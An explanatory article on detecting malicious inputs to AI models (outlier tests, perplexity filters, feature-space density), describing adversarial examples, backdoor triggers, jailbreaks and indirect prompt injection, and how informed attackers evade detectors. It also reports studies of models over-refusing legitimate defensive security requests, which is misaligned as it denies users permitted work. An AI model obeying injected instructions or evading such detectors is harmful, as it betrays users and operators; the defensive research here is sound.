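# Detecting malicious inputs to AI models with outlier tests, internal features and explanations

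## What malicious inputs are and how a detector judges them

A malicious input is one that someone has made or chosen to cause behaviour that an AI model's operator does not want. It may be an image, a sound recording, a typed prompt, or a web page that a language model reads while working on something else. A detector examines each input as it arrives, or the model's reaction to it, and raises an alarm if it finds signs of an attack. The operator can then block the input, pass it to a person, or let the model answer and monitor it more closely.

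Researchers showed in 2004 that they could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. This history comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Detection is one of several defences. A developer can also clean the training data or harden the model during training. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort defences by the stage of a model's life at which they act. They place input detection at the last stage, when the model is already in use and the defender controls only the inputs. Detection is attractive in practice because an operator can add a detector to a finished model without retraining it, but it does not remove the flaw behind the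 attack.

### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an ordinary input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For example, shifting the brightness of pixels in a photograph of a cat by amounts too small to see can make an image classifier label it a toaster, while a person still sees a cat. The shifts look like faint noise, but the attacker has calculated them to push the model's answer in a chosen direction. The changes can also be visible. Vassilev and colleagues describe black and white stickers that mislead a classifier of road signs, and printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition.

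A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a model misbehave because someone has tampered with the model beforehand, for instance by adding doctored examples to its training data. The pattern might be a small square of white pixels in the corner of a picture. The tampered model labels ordinary photographs correctly but labels any picture with the white square "parrot". The attacker wants a pattern that is rare in normal use, since the model's owners would notice the misbehaviour if a common pattern set it off.

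A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model comply with a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. The attacker is the user. For example, a user might ask a chatbot that normally refuses to swear to play a rude pirate, and the chatbot then swears in character.

In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read, intending them to replace the user's own. For example, a recipe page might contain white text on a white background that tells any AI system to end its answer with a compliment to ducks. A reader who asks for a summary then gets one with the compliment added. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues call it *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker never deals with the model directly.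 Hidden text could also ask an assistant with access to someone's email to do something harmful.

### When the text does not settle the matter

A plainly worded harmful request, such as "write me a program that steals passwords", is a different problem, because the harm is in the subject and nothing is disguised. A filter for forbidden subjects has a fair chance of catching it, but a detector that looks for signs of manipulation may find none.

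Requests that are acceptable from one person and dangerous from another are even harder to judge. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". The code's owner could send this request to fix the vulnerabilities, but a thief who has copied the code could send the same words to exploit them. A detector that receives only the text has to give both requests the same score, however much the detector is improved.

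In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for identical actions that differed only in their introductory words. The models refused one and carried out the other. Linder and colleagues conclude that intent cannot, in general, be deduced reliably from a request. They recommend that developers judge its technical substance by asking how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm could follow, and how useful the same answer would be to a defender.

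*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 prompts that student teams had written while defending live computer systems in a US competition, so every prompt was legitimate. The models refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. Prompts that said "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) were also refused more often, perhaps because attackers make the same claim. The models in that test date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse different prompts, but some of the sensitivity to wording has lasted. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test built from matched prompts, keeps the task fixed and varies only the intent, from benign through ambiguous to malicious. On the ambiguous versions, small changes of wording often changed what models did.

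Developers have responded by considering more than the text of a request. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals prove who they are and what they may test, and the company relaxes its automatic blocks accordingly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a trial of ten simulated attack tasks, each attempted five times. The safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt for an unverified user, and none for a user with clearance for authorised attack testing. The text still matters, because every tier of the programme bars requests that state a malicious purpose.

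Sometimes even a long review of an account doesn't establish whether the user means harm. In 2026, Anthropic cut off several life-science researchers without establishing whether their aims were good or bad, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. One of them had wanted help with a grant proposal on modifying a virus, which can be legitimate science. Anthropic blocked the researchers because their work was sensitive and they had got round regional restrictions and obscured what the work was for. A person can also split a dangerous project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks, so that no single input is malicious by itself.

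Another response is to focus less on the asker's intent and more on whether the answer is safe. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how the company trained GPT-5 this way, using the example of someone who asks how to ignite fireworks. Under the older approach, the model complied or refused depending on the user's apparent intent. The newer approach penalises unsafe answers and otherwise rewards helpful ones, so the model can respond to a doubtful question with general guidance and leave out the risky details.

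### From an input to a score

Detection in the narrower sense starts from something measurable, such as the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. The network works in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes on a new list. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations. If a layer produces 512 activations, they are the coordinates of the input in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's feature space.

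Distance in feature space works as it does in ordinary geometry. Write h(x) for the list of activations that input x produces, and the distance between inputs x and y is

distance(x, y) = √[(h₁(x) − h₁(y))² + (h₂(x) − h₂(y))² + … ]

with one term for each number in the list. Two photographs of cats may have hardly a pixel in common and still land close together in the later layers, because training has taught the network to treat them alike. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason for looking at activations when hunting for doctored data: they hold a compressed version of what the input means, and differences hard to see in the pixels can stand out there.

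In 2018, Carrara, Falchi and colleagues tracked images through the layers of an image recognition model. An authentic image tends to stay close to training images of the same class. An adversarial image, which looks like one class but is labelled as another, usually moves away from them at some layer. The researchers measured each image's distance from reference points at each layer and used these distances to estimate how authentic the image was. A measurable property like this, which a detector treats as a sign of attack, is called a trace.

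Most detectors reduce the trace to a single score s(x), where higher means more suspicious. The operator picks a threshold t, and the detector flags every input with s(x) > t. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags.

Lowering a detector's threshold can raise both its true-positive rate and its false-positive rate. Suppose three attacks score 9, 7 and 4, and four ordinary inputs score 6, 3, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 6.5, the detector catches two of the three attacks and flags no ordinary inputs. With a threshold of 3.5, it catches all three attacks but also flags one of the four ordinary inputs. A detector can reach a true-positive rate of 100% by flagging everything, so that rate is uninformative without the false-positive rate.

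Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random attack scores above a random ordinary input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The toy case has twelve possible pairs of an attack and an ordinary input, and the attack scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Campbell and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict which of their prompts a model would refuse. A classifier that received a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning reached an AUC of 0.827. One that received only whether the prompt contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation reached 0.572.

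A detector with a high AUC can still miss every attack when few false positives are allowed. Suppose 1% of ordinary inputs score higher than any attack, and every attack scores higher than the other 99%. The AUC is 0.99, but the detector catches no attacks at any false-positive rate below 1%.

### Where detectors look and how they decide

One way to classify nearly all detectors is by what they examine: the raw input, the activations, the model's answer, or an explanation of the answer. An explanation is usually an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. If a white square in the corner of an image accounts for nearly all of the answer "parrot", the input is worth investigating.

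Detectors also differ in how they decide. Some measure how far an input lies from a reference set of ordinary inputs and flag the distant ones, called outliers. Others use a classifier trained on examples of attacks. A small classifier of this kind that is trained on a model's activations is called a probe. Others run a consistency test, in which they change the input slightly, for example by blurring a picture or dropping some words, then run the model again and compare the results.

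| Where the detector looks | Distance from ordinary data | Classifier trained on attacks | Consistency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | How improbable the pixels or words are | A text filter trained on known jailbreaks | Not possible without running the model |
| Activations | How far the input lies from ordinary ones in feature space | A probe | How far the point moves after a small disturbance |
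| Answer | How unusual the model's confidence is | A filter trained on harmful answers | Whether the answer survives the disturbance |
| Explanation | How unusual the attribution is | A classifier trained on attributions from attacks | Whether the attribution shifts after the disturbance |

Where a detector looks affects how much computation is used and when the test can run. A test on the raw input can run before the model does any work, but a test on the answer has to wait until the model produces one. This is awkward if the model is an agent and its answer is an action, such as sending an email.

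How a detector decides what to flag affects which attacks it misses. In computer security, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) compared two kinds of software that watch networks for break-ins. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual, while signature detection flags whatever matches a description of bad behaviour written in advance. Anomaly detection is meant to catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but in the published tests its false alarm rate was at least ten times what Axelsson considered tolerable. The best signature systems came close to the tolerable rate, but their detection rate fell sharply when the testers introduced unfamiliar attacks. Outlier tests and attack-trained classifiers for AI models face much the same trade-off. The parallel is imperfect because a trained classifier, unlike a fixed signature, can generalise beyond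 its examples, and experiments are needed to show how far it does so.

### The argument behind every detector

However it works, a detector protects a model only if three premises hold:

1. The attack leaves a trace.
2. Ordinary inputs rarely show that trace.
3. The attacker cannot remove the trace and still succeed.

A detector misses any attack that leaves no trace. The thief's question about vulnerabilities is the extreme case, because nothing in its text reveals the attack. More often, some attacks leave a trace and others don't, so a true-positive rate applies only to the attacks tested. For example, a detector that catches noisy adversarial pictures may still miss stickers.

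If ordinary inputs also show the trace, the detector raises false alarms. Campbell's students ran into a similar problem, because people who defend computers use the same vocabulary as people who attack them. With outlier tests, false alarms are easy to limit on the reference data but hard to limit in use. An operator can set the threshold so that exactly 1% of the reference data exceeds it, which fixes the false-positive rate at 1% for similar inputs. That rate can rise, even without an attack, when customers submit inputs unlike the reference data, such as text in Welsh or photos taken at night. This difference between the inputs a detector was built on and those it later receives is called distribution shift.

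An unusual request is not necessarily malicious, though the two traits may be correlated. Linder and colleagues treat a request's rarity among legitimate users as only a hint of bad intent.

The premise that an attacker cannot remove the trace and still succeed is the easiest to neglect, because a detector can do very well in a test that doesn't check it. In such a test, a researcher collects attacks and ordinary inputs and reports how well the detector separates them, but none of the attackers tried to avoid the detector. Vassilev and colleagues document defences that looked strong against weak attacks and then broke under stronger ones. If an attacker can remove the trace only by spoiling the attack, the detector has done its job. If removing the trace makes attacks slower, more expensive or less reliable, the detector has done part of its job.

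### What the attacker knows

Whether an attacker can remove the trace depends first on whether they know someone is looking for it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) follows earlier work by Biggio and colleagues in separating three levels of attacker knowledge. F denotes the model and D denotes the detector.

- The unaware attacker builds attacks against F and has no idea that D exists. The literature's term is "zero-knowledge".
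- The partly informed attacker knows what kind of detector D is and how its makers trained it, but has neither the finished detector nor the exact training data. ("Limited-knowledge".)
- The fully informed attacker also knows D's internal parameters, and can try to defeat F and D at the same time. ("Perfect-knowledge".)

An informed attacker is one at either of the last two levels who takes the detector into account. Even partial knowledge can help an attacker a great deal. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors for image classifiers, describes the partly informed attacker as someone who builds an estimate of the detector and designs the attack to beat that estimate.

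These levels are easy to confuse with an older set of terms. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little beyond what the public interface reveals, and gray-box attacks lie between the two. Many papers apply these terms to the model alone, so a "white-box" attacker may know every weight in F and nothing about D. A detector that stops such an attacker has stopped only someone who is unaware of it. Carrara and colleagues make clear that their results are of this kind. Their detector did well under the zero-knowledge assumption, and they left attackers who know about the defence to later work.

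Results against attackers who know how a detector works count for more than results against attackers who don't, because attackers tend to learn about the detector over time. Axelsson thought that once a detection product went on sale, its signatures could not stay secret and the more skilled intruders would adapt. A company that runs its detector on its own servers can hide more, and it is reasonable to assume that someone who copies a jailbreak from a web forum is unaware of the detector. But attackers can still send inputs and see which ones get through. If a detector has no results against informed attackers, the premise about removal remains an open question.

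### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Most inputs to most AI systems are harmless, so even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real attacks.

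The general formula is Bayes' theorem, a standard rule for reversing a conditional probability. Let p be the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks, and write TPR and FPR for the two rates. Then

P(attack | alarm) = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where the left-hand side is the probability that an input is an attack, given that the detector has flagged it. Cut the false-positive rate to 0.05% and leave everything else alone, and the false alarms fall from 9,999 to about 500. Now about 16% of alarms are real. Perfecting the other rate achieves far less: with a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that caught every single attack would still be right in only about 1% of its alarms. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector in the example could afford to flag only about one ordinary input in 10,500.

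Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection. He imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each touching ten records, so that p is 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of alarms to be genuine. He thought that with 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, people would stop caring about alarms. He concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He admitted that his input figures were assumptions, and he partly guessed the tolerance of human operators from studies of power stations and paper mills, but the formula does not depend on these figures.

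The same arithmetic makes the absence of a flag look more reassuring than it should. In the example, 99.99% of inputs are harmless before anyone installs a detector, so an operator's report that over 99.99% of unflagged inputs were harmless is almost no evidence that the detector works.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the service responds to it. If the service blocks every flagged input, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate turns away about 105 ordinary users for each attacker it stops, and one with a 0.05% rate turns away about five. If the service instead sends flagged inputs to a slower, more careful check, it can tolerate many more false alarms. The base rate of attacks also varies, and during a concentrated campaign it might climb to 1 input in 100. The same detector with the 1% false-positive rate would then be right in nearly half of its alarms.

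## Outlier detection on the raw image or text

The simplest outlier tests work on the pixels or words themselves, and most of them need no examples of attacks.

### Unusual inputs and malicious inputs

An outlier is an input that lies far from the ordinary inputs the defender uses as a reference. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the reference data, like a photo of a house number sent to a system built for animals and vehicles. An input is malicious because of its sender's purpose, which neither term describes.

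An input can be malicious, out-of-distribution or an outlier, and none of these properties implies another. A harmless question in Welsh is out-of-distribution for a filter built on English prompts, and probably an outlier too. A jailbreak in fluent English can be malicious without being either. Ordinary data also contain outliers, such as the strangest thousand or so of a million prompts from the same customers. An out-of-distribution input is not an outlier if the chosen measure does not capture the difference. Outlier detection therefore catches attacks only when they are stranger than nearly all legitimate traffic.

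### Comparing batches of images

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must differ statistically from a model's training data, because otherwise the model would classify them correctly. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of inputs. Take a function f that turns each input into a number, average it over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The MMD is the largest gap that any function in a chosen family can produce:

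MMD(X, Y) = max over f of [average of f over X − average of f over Y]

If both sets come from the same source, no function in the family separates the averages by much. Nobody has to try the functions one by one. The usual family rests on a similarity score k, which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones, and the maximum then has a simple form:

MMD² = (average k within X) + (average k within Y) − 2 × (average k between X and Y)

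Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 within each set. If it is also 0.6 between the sets, the MMD is zero. If it is 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Two samples from the same source also differ a little by chance. Grosse and colleagues estimated these differences by resampling the data 10,000 times, and raised an alarm when a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. On images of handwritten digits, a batch of 50 adversarial examples from a standard attack was enough to raise the alarm in all 200 repetitions. An attack that changed about 20 pixels per image required a batch of 100, and one that changed a single pixel on average went undetected even in batches of 500.

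The test needs a batch because a single input gives very little evidence about its source, just as one toss cannot show that a coin is biased. An alarm therefore shows that a batch contains attacks but does not identify them. The test also grew weaker as the share of ordinary images in the batch rose.

To judge single inputs, Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier to put adversarial examples in an extra "outlier" class. On the digits, it flagged over 99.9% of examples from the standard attack and 84% from an attack that edits a few pixels. It also wrongly flagged about 0.5% of ordinary images. Despite its name, the outlier class is trained on attacks, and it can fail on unfamiliar ones. A version trained only on the standard attack flagged fewer than 10% of the examples with a few edited pixels. Training on those edited examples worked much better for detecting the standard attack.

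### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns what the images in a collection look like, and some generative models can also compute how probable a given image is. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used one called PixelCNN, which goes through an image in order and predicts each pixel from the earlier ones. The probability of the image is the product of these predictions:

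p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

To turn this into a test for single images, Song and colleagues ranked each new image by probability among the training images. If T of the N training images are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). For example, if four of 999 training images are no more probable than the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A low p-value suggests that the image came from a different distribution than the training images.

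The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs and trucks. Adversarial changes of at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, which people can barely see, consistently lowered the likelihood the PixelCNN assigned to an image, even though the model had trained only on clean images. Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, although it does far less damage to a classifier's accuracy. A drop in likelihood is therefore a sign of small disturbances in general, including harmless ones.

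*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) revealed a more basic problem, which is that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to its own training data. The researchers trained a model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photos of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability density divided by the number of colour values in the image. A lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.46, the training photos 3.39, and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a gap of about one bit per value makes a typical house number roughly 2 to the power of 3,300 times more likely under the model than a typical CIFAR-10 photo. PixelCNN, the kind of model behind PixelDefend, showed the same reversal.

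Nalisnick and colleagues linked the effect partly to how much the images in each collection vary. A very probable outcome can still be untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600. Similarly, an image with little variation can be very probable but untypical.

A natural fix is to flag inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tested this. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, so it again worked much better on larger batches. Other researchers looked for outliers in activations instead of pixels.

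### Perplexity, the likelihood test for text

Language models make the same kind of test possible for text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token n)])

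If a model assigns probability 1/10 to each token in a text, the text's perplexity is 10, as if each token were picked from ten equally likely options. Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for gibberish.

Because perplexity is computed from an average over tokens, a long ordinary passage can hide a short odd one. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, of which 90 have probability 0.1 and 10 have probability 0.0001. The negative base-10 logarithm of the probability is 1 for each ordinary token and 4 for each odd one, so the average is (90 + 40)/100 = 1.3. The ten odd tokens alone have a perplexity of 10,000, but the perplexity of the whole prompt is 10 to the power of 1.3, or about 20, which is unremarkable.

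Many detectors therefore compute perplexity in short windows and flag a prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. But if the ten unusual tokens are split evenly between two ten-token windows, each window's perplexity is only about 316. Sliding the window one token at a time avoids this. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further by judging individual tokens in context.

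Short texts have the opposite problem, because a single odd token can dominate the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises the perplexity to 1,045, while changing the word to "bad", which reverses the meaning, raises it only to 237.

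### The first filters for jailbreaks

In 2023, researchers published a program that finds jailbreaks automatically. It adds a suffix to a request that a model would normally refuse and keeps changing the suffix until the model complies. The resulting suffixes looked like gibberish, so perplexity filters were a natural way to try to detect them.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023, *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 attack prompts with machine-made suffixes and some 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, and the best single threshold was 997. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, whereas a prompt with a suffix is fairly long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of the 359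 machine-made attacks in the test data but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) compared a perplexity filter on the whole prompt with one on windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so that only the adversarial suffix could trigger the filter. On five small chatbots, the whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of the attacks and the windowed filter let through none.

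There is a mathematical reason for this success. Suppose an attack consists of n tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, and ordinary text follows the language model's own probabilities. The best possible test compares the probability of the text under each assumption, and that comparison depends only on perplexity:

(1/n) × ln [p(text | language model) / p(text | random tokens)] = ln V − ln(perplexity)

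For texts of a given length, no test catches more random strings than a perplexity test at the same false-positive rate. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) makes this point about secret phrases that developers build into a model to prove ownership. An optimiser much like the one that generates adversarial suffixes had produced 128 of these phrases, and perplexity separated them almost perfectly from real chatbot queries. However, real attacks are not purely random, and the guarantee weakens as they become more fluent.

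### ONION and backdoor triggers

Perplexity can also locate a suspicious word inside a sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used it against backdoor triggers in text classifiers. Many triggers at the time were rare, meaningless words such as "cf", which attackers inserted into ordinary sentences. ONION deletes each word in turn and measures how much the perplexity falls:

suspicion of word i = perplexity of the sentence − perplexity without word i

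Suppose "I really love cf this 3D movie" has a perplexity of 600 under GPT-2, and deleting "cf" lowers it to 150. The suspicion score of "cf" is the difference, 450. If deleting "movie" raises the perplexity to 700, the score of "movie" is −100. ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier, so it neutralizes the input without blocking it.

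Across three text datasets and five attacks, ONION cut the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on ordinary text by about one point. On film reviews with a rare trigger word, the success rate fell from 100% to 38%. ONION also removed an average of 0.63 words from each ordinary review, mostly rare ones. In one review containing the trigger "mn", it deleted both the trigger and the harmless word "screen", but the classifier usually still classified reviews correctly after such deletions.

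ONION was weaker when the trigger was a whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie". That attack still succeeded about 76% of the time on the same film reviews. Each word in the inserted sentence fits its neighbours, so deleting a single word barely improves the text's fluency.

Measuring the perplexity of whole sentences does not solve this. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) ranked the training examples for a film-review classifier by perplexity. Someone checking them from the highest perplexity down would have to read about 20,000 examples to find 80% of the doctored ones.

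### Attacks that read like ordinary text

More recent work confirms that the first premise, that the attack leaves a trace, fails for well-written jailbreaks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity detector with ten-token windows on 100 jailbreak prompts that used devices like role play and invented scenarios. Most came from public sources such as forums and code repositories. Pairing each prompt with six models and five thresholds gave 3,000 records, and the detector raised no alarms in any of them, including the 346 in which the jailbreak worked. The sample contains only 100 distinct prompts, but they scored at or below the ordinary range, and no threshold could catch them without also blocking most legitimate users.

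Small changes to long documents can also go unnoticed. *Someone Hid It* (2026) found that when an attacker altered documents to manipulate AI search systems, the documents' perplexity rose but stayed within the natural range of the collection.

An attacker may write a request in a simple cipher that the language model can interpret but a filter cannot. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate encoded prompts from plain ones, and proposed counting the characters per token instead. Common strings of letters have their own tokens, while a cipher turns words into uncommon strings that need more tokens. One English passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens in plain form and 294 in cipher, so the average fell from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. With a threshold between 2.7 and 2.9, depending on the model, the test separated plain from encoded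 English with over 99% accuracy. The test doesn't measure whether a prompt is malicious, so it would also flag harmless encoded data pasted in by a programmer.

Some newer suffixes read fairly naturally but may still leave a faint trace over many tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, report that such suffixes can match ordinary prompts in overall perplexity. Individual windows can still spike, but an isolated spike doesn't show that a suffix has begun. Their detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the language model is about the next token. It takes the operator's own instructions as the normal level and keeps a running total of the excess. In its standard form, with z as the standardised entropy of the current token and c as a small allowance, the rule is

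new total = max(0, old total + z − c)

With c = 0.5 and an alarm level of 4, a single spike of z = 3 raises the total to 2.5, which falls back to zero over the next few average tokens. A steady z of 1.5 adds 1 per token and soon triggers the alarm. A legitimate user might also cause a lasting shift by switching from a question to a pasted log file.

### Ordinary inputs that look strange

The second premise, that ordinary inputs rarely show the trace, depends on who uses the system. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a broad review, describes perplexity filters as appealing because legitimate inputs are rarely improbable. But in 2023 measurements on a standard set of harmless instructions, Jain and colleagues' filters flagged 6% of prompts when they scored the whole text and 9% when they used windows. If 1 input in 10,000 were an attack,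 at most about 1 in 900 flagged inputs would be an attack at the 9% rate. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop so many harmless queries and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

The false positive rate also depends on the language model that computes the score. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the harmless prompts with one chatbot and 16% with another. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that perplexities from different models are not comparable, so an operator who changes the scoring model has to set the threshold again.

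False alarms affect some users more than others. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in harmless prompts that contained program code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Counting characters per token has a similar weakness. Zychlinski and Kainan found that Chinese and Arabic text scored much like encoded English on this measure, and added a second test to tell them apart. A filter tuned on fluent English may work well on average but still block many programmers and people writing in other languages.

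When a chatbot has a narrow purpose, an unusual message is more likely to be unwanted. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, studied a chatbot that plays patients for medical students. Their detector scores each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task, and a classifier combines the scores. On 281 messages from conversations not used in training, the best version caught 50 of the 61 jailbreak attempts and wrongly flagged 17 of the 220 other messages. The study also counted steering the chatbot off its task as a jailbreak, so irrelevance is a much better clue here than it would be for a general assistant.

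### Attackers who know about the filter

The third premise, that the attacker cannot remove the trace and still succeed, fails for likelihood tests on images. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) confirmed that a PixelCNN test catches attackers who don't know about it, but found that attackers who do can evade it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that later attacks defeated their approach, although these attacks needed more computation.

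Outlier detection initially looked more promising for text than for images. An attacker can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a token outright, so it is harder to make a string both fluent and effective. When Jain and colleagues designed attacks with knowledge of the windowed filter, only about 20% passed it, at the strongest setting that left the attacks working at all. They warned that better optimisers might change this. *LatentBreak* (2025) later reported fluent machine-made jailbreaks that windowed filters failed to stop. In tests by *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), several newer backdoors also withstood ONION, still working 98% to 100% of the time after it had cleaned the input.

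These filters remain useful only against crude attacks, such as gibberish suffixes copied from the internet, simple ciphers and meaningless trigger words. Such attacks come from people who don't expect a filter or can't adapt to it. Computing a prompt's perplexity with a small language model takes little compute, so an operator can reasonably use it to choose which prompts to examine more closely.

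## Distance and density in feature space

Likelihood tests on pixels react to small disturbances in general, including harmless noise. Tests on activations are meant to react specifically to a mismatch between what an image shows and where the network places it in feature space.

Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a cat so that a classifier labels it a toaster. In the early layers, the photo's features should still be close to those of other cat photos, because its pixels have hardly changed. By the last layer, its features must have moved towards those of toaster photos, or the label would still be "cat". But the photo shows no slots or lever, so its features may end up near those of real toaster photos without quite matching any of them.

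In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that ordinary images lie on thin curved surfaces, called manifolds, within the space of all possible images, and that an adversarial change pushes an image off its surface. Earlier work suggested that deeper layers flatten these surfaces, which makes straight-line distances more informative there, so they measured distances in the last hidden layer. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, they tracked images through each step of an attack. The images moved from a region dense with examples of their true class towards one dense with examples of the wrong class, and the density of the wrong class usually overtook that of the true class near the step at which the model's label changed.

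### Kernel density

Kernel density measures how crowded a point's surroundings are. For an image x that the model assigns to class t, the score is

K(x) = average of exp(−distance(x, y)² / σ²) over all training images y of class t

A training image close to x adds almost 1 to the average, and a distant one adds almost nothing. With σ = 1 and three training images at distances 0.5, 1 and 2, the density is about 0.39. At distances 2, 2.5 and 3, it drops to about 0.007. The bandwidth σ determines what counts as close. If it is too small, even ordinary images look isolated, and if it is too large, ordinary and unusual images get similar densities.

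The comparison uses only examples from the predicted class. The altered cat image may have many cat images nearby, but the model classified it as a toaster, so the test compares it only with toaster images.

Density fails when the altered image lies very close to real examples of the wrong class, for instance in a small pocket of misclassified points surrounded by those examples. Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second score. They ran the network 50 times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and measured how much the answer varied. Together, the two scores reached an AUC of 0.93 on handwritten digits, 0.90 on house numbers and 0.86 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The ordinary inputs in this test included images with random noise as large as the adversarial changes, so the detector could not succeed just by detecting that an image had been altered.

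Each score caught some altered images that the other missed. One attack kept altering each image well after its label had changed. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the resulting images made the network more uncertain than the originals did, but 99% had a lower density. The combined detector's lowest AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.72, against a simple attack that changes the image in a single step. None of these attackers knew about the detector, and a later re-test showed that attackers who know about it can evade kernel density.

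### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two points can have equally dense surroundings but differ in how their neighbours are arranged. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with one ordinary and one adversarial point. Both have 50 neighbours, the same mean distance to them and the same kernel density, but the ordinary point's neighbours spread out in about 1.5 dimensions and the adversarial point's in about 4.4.

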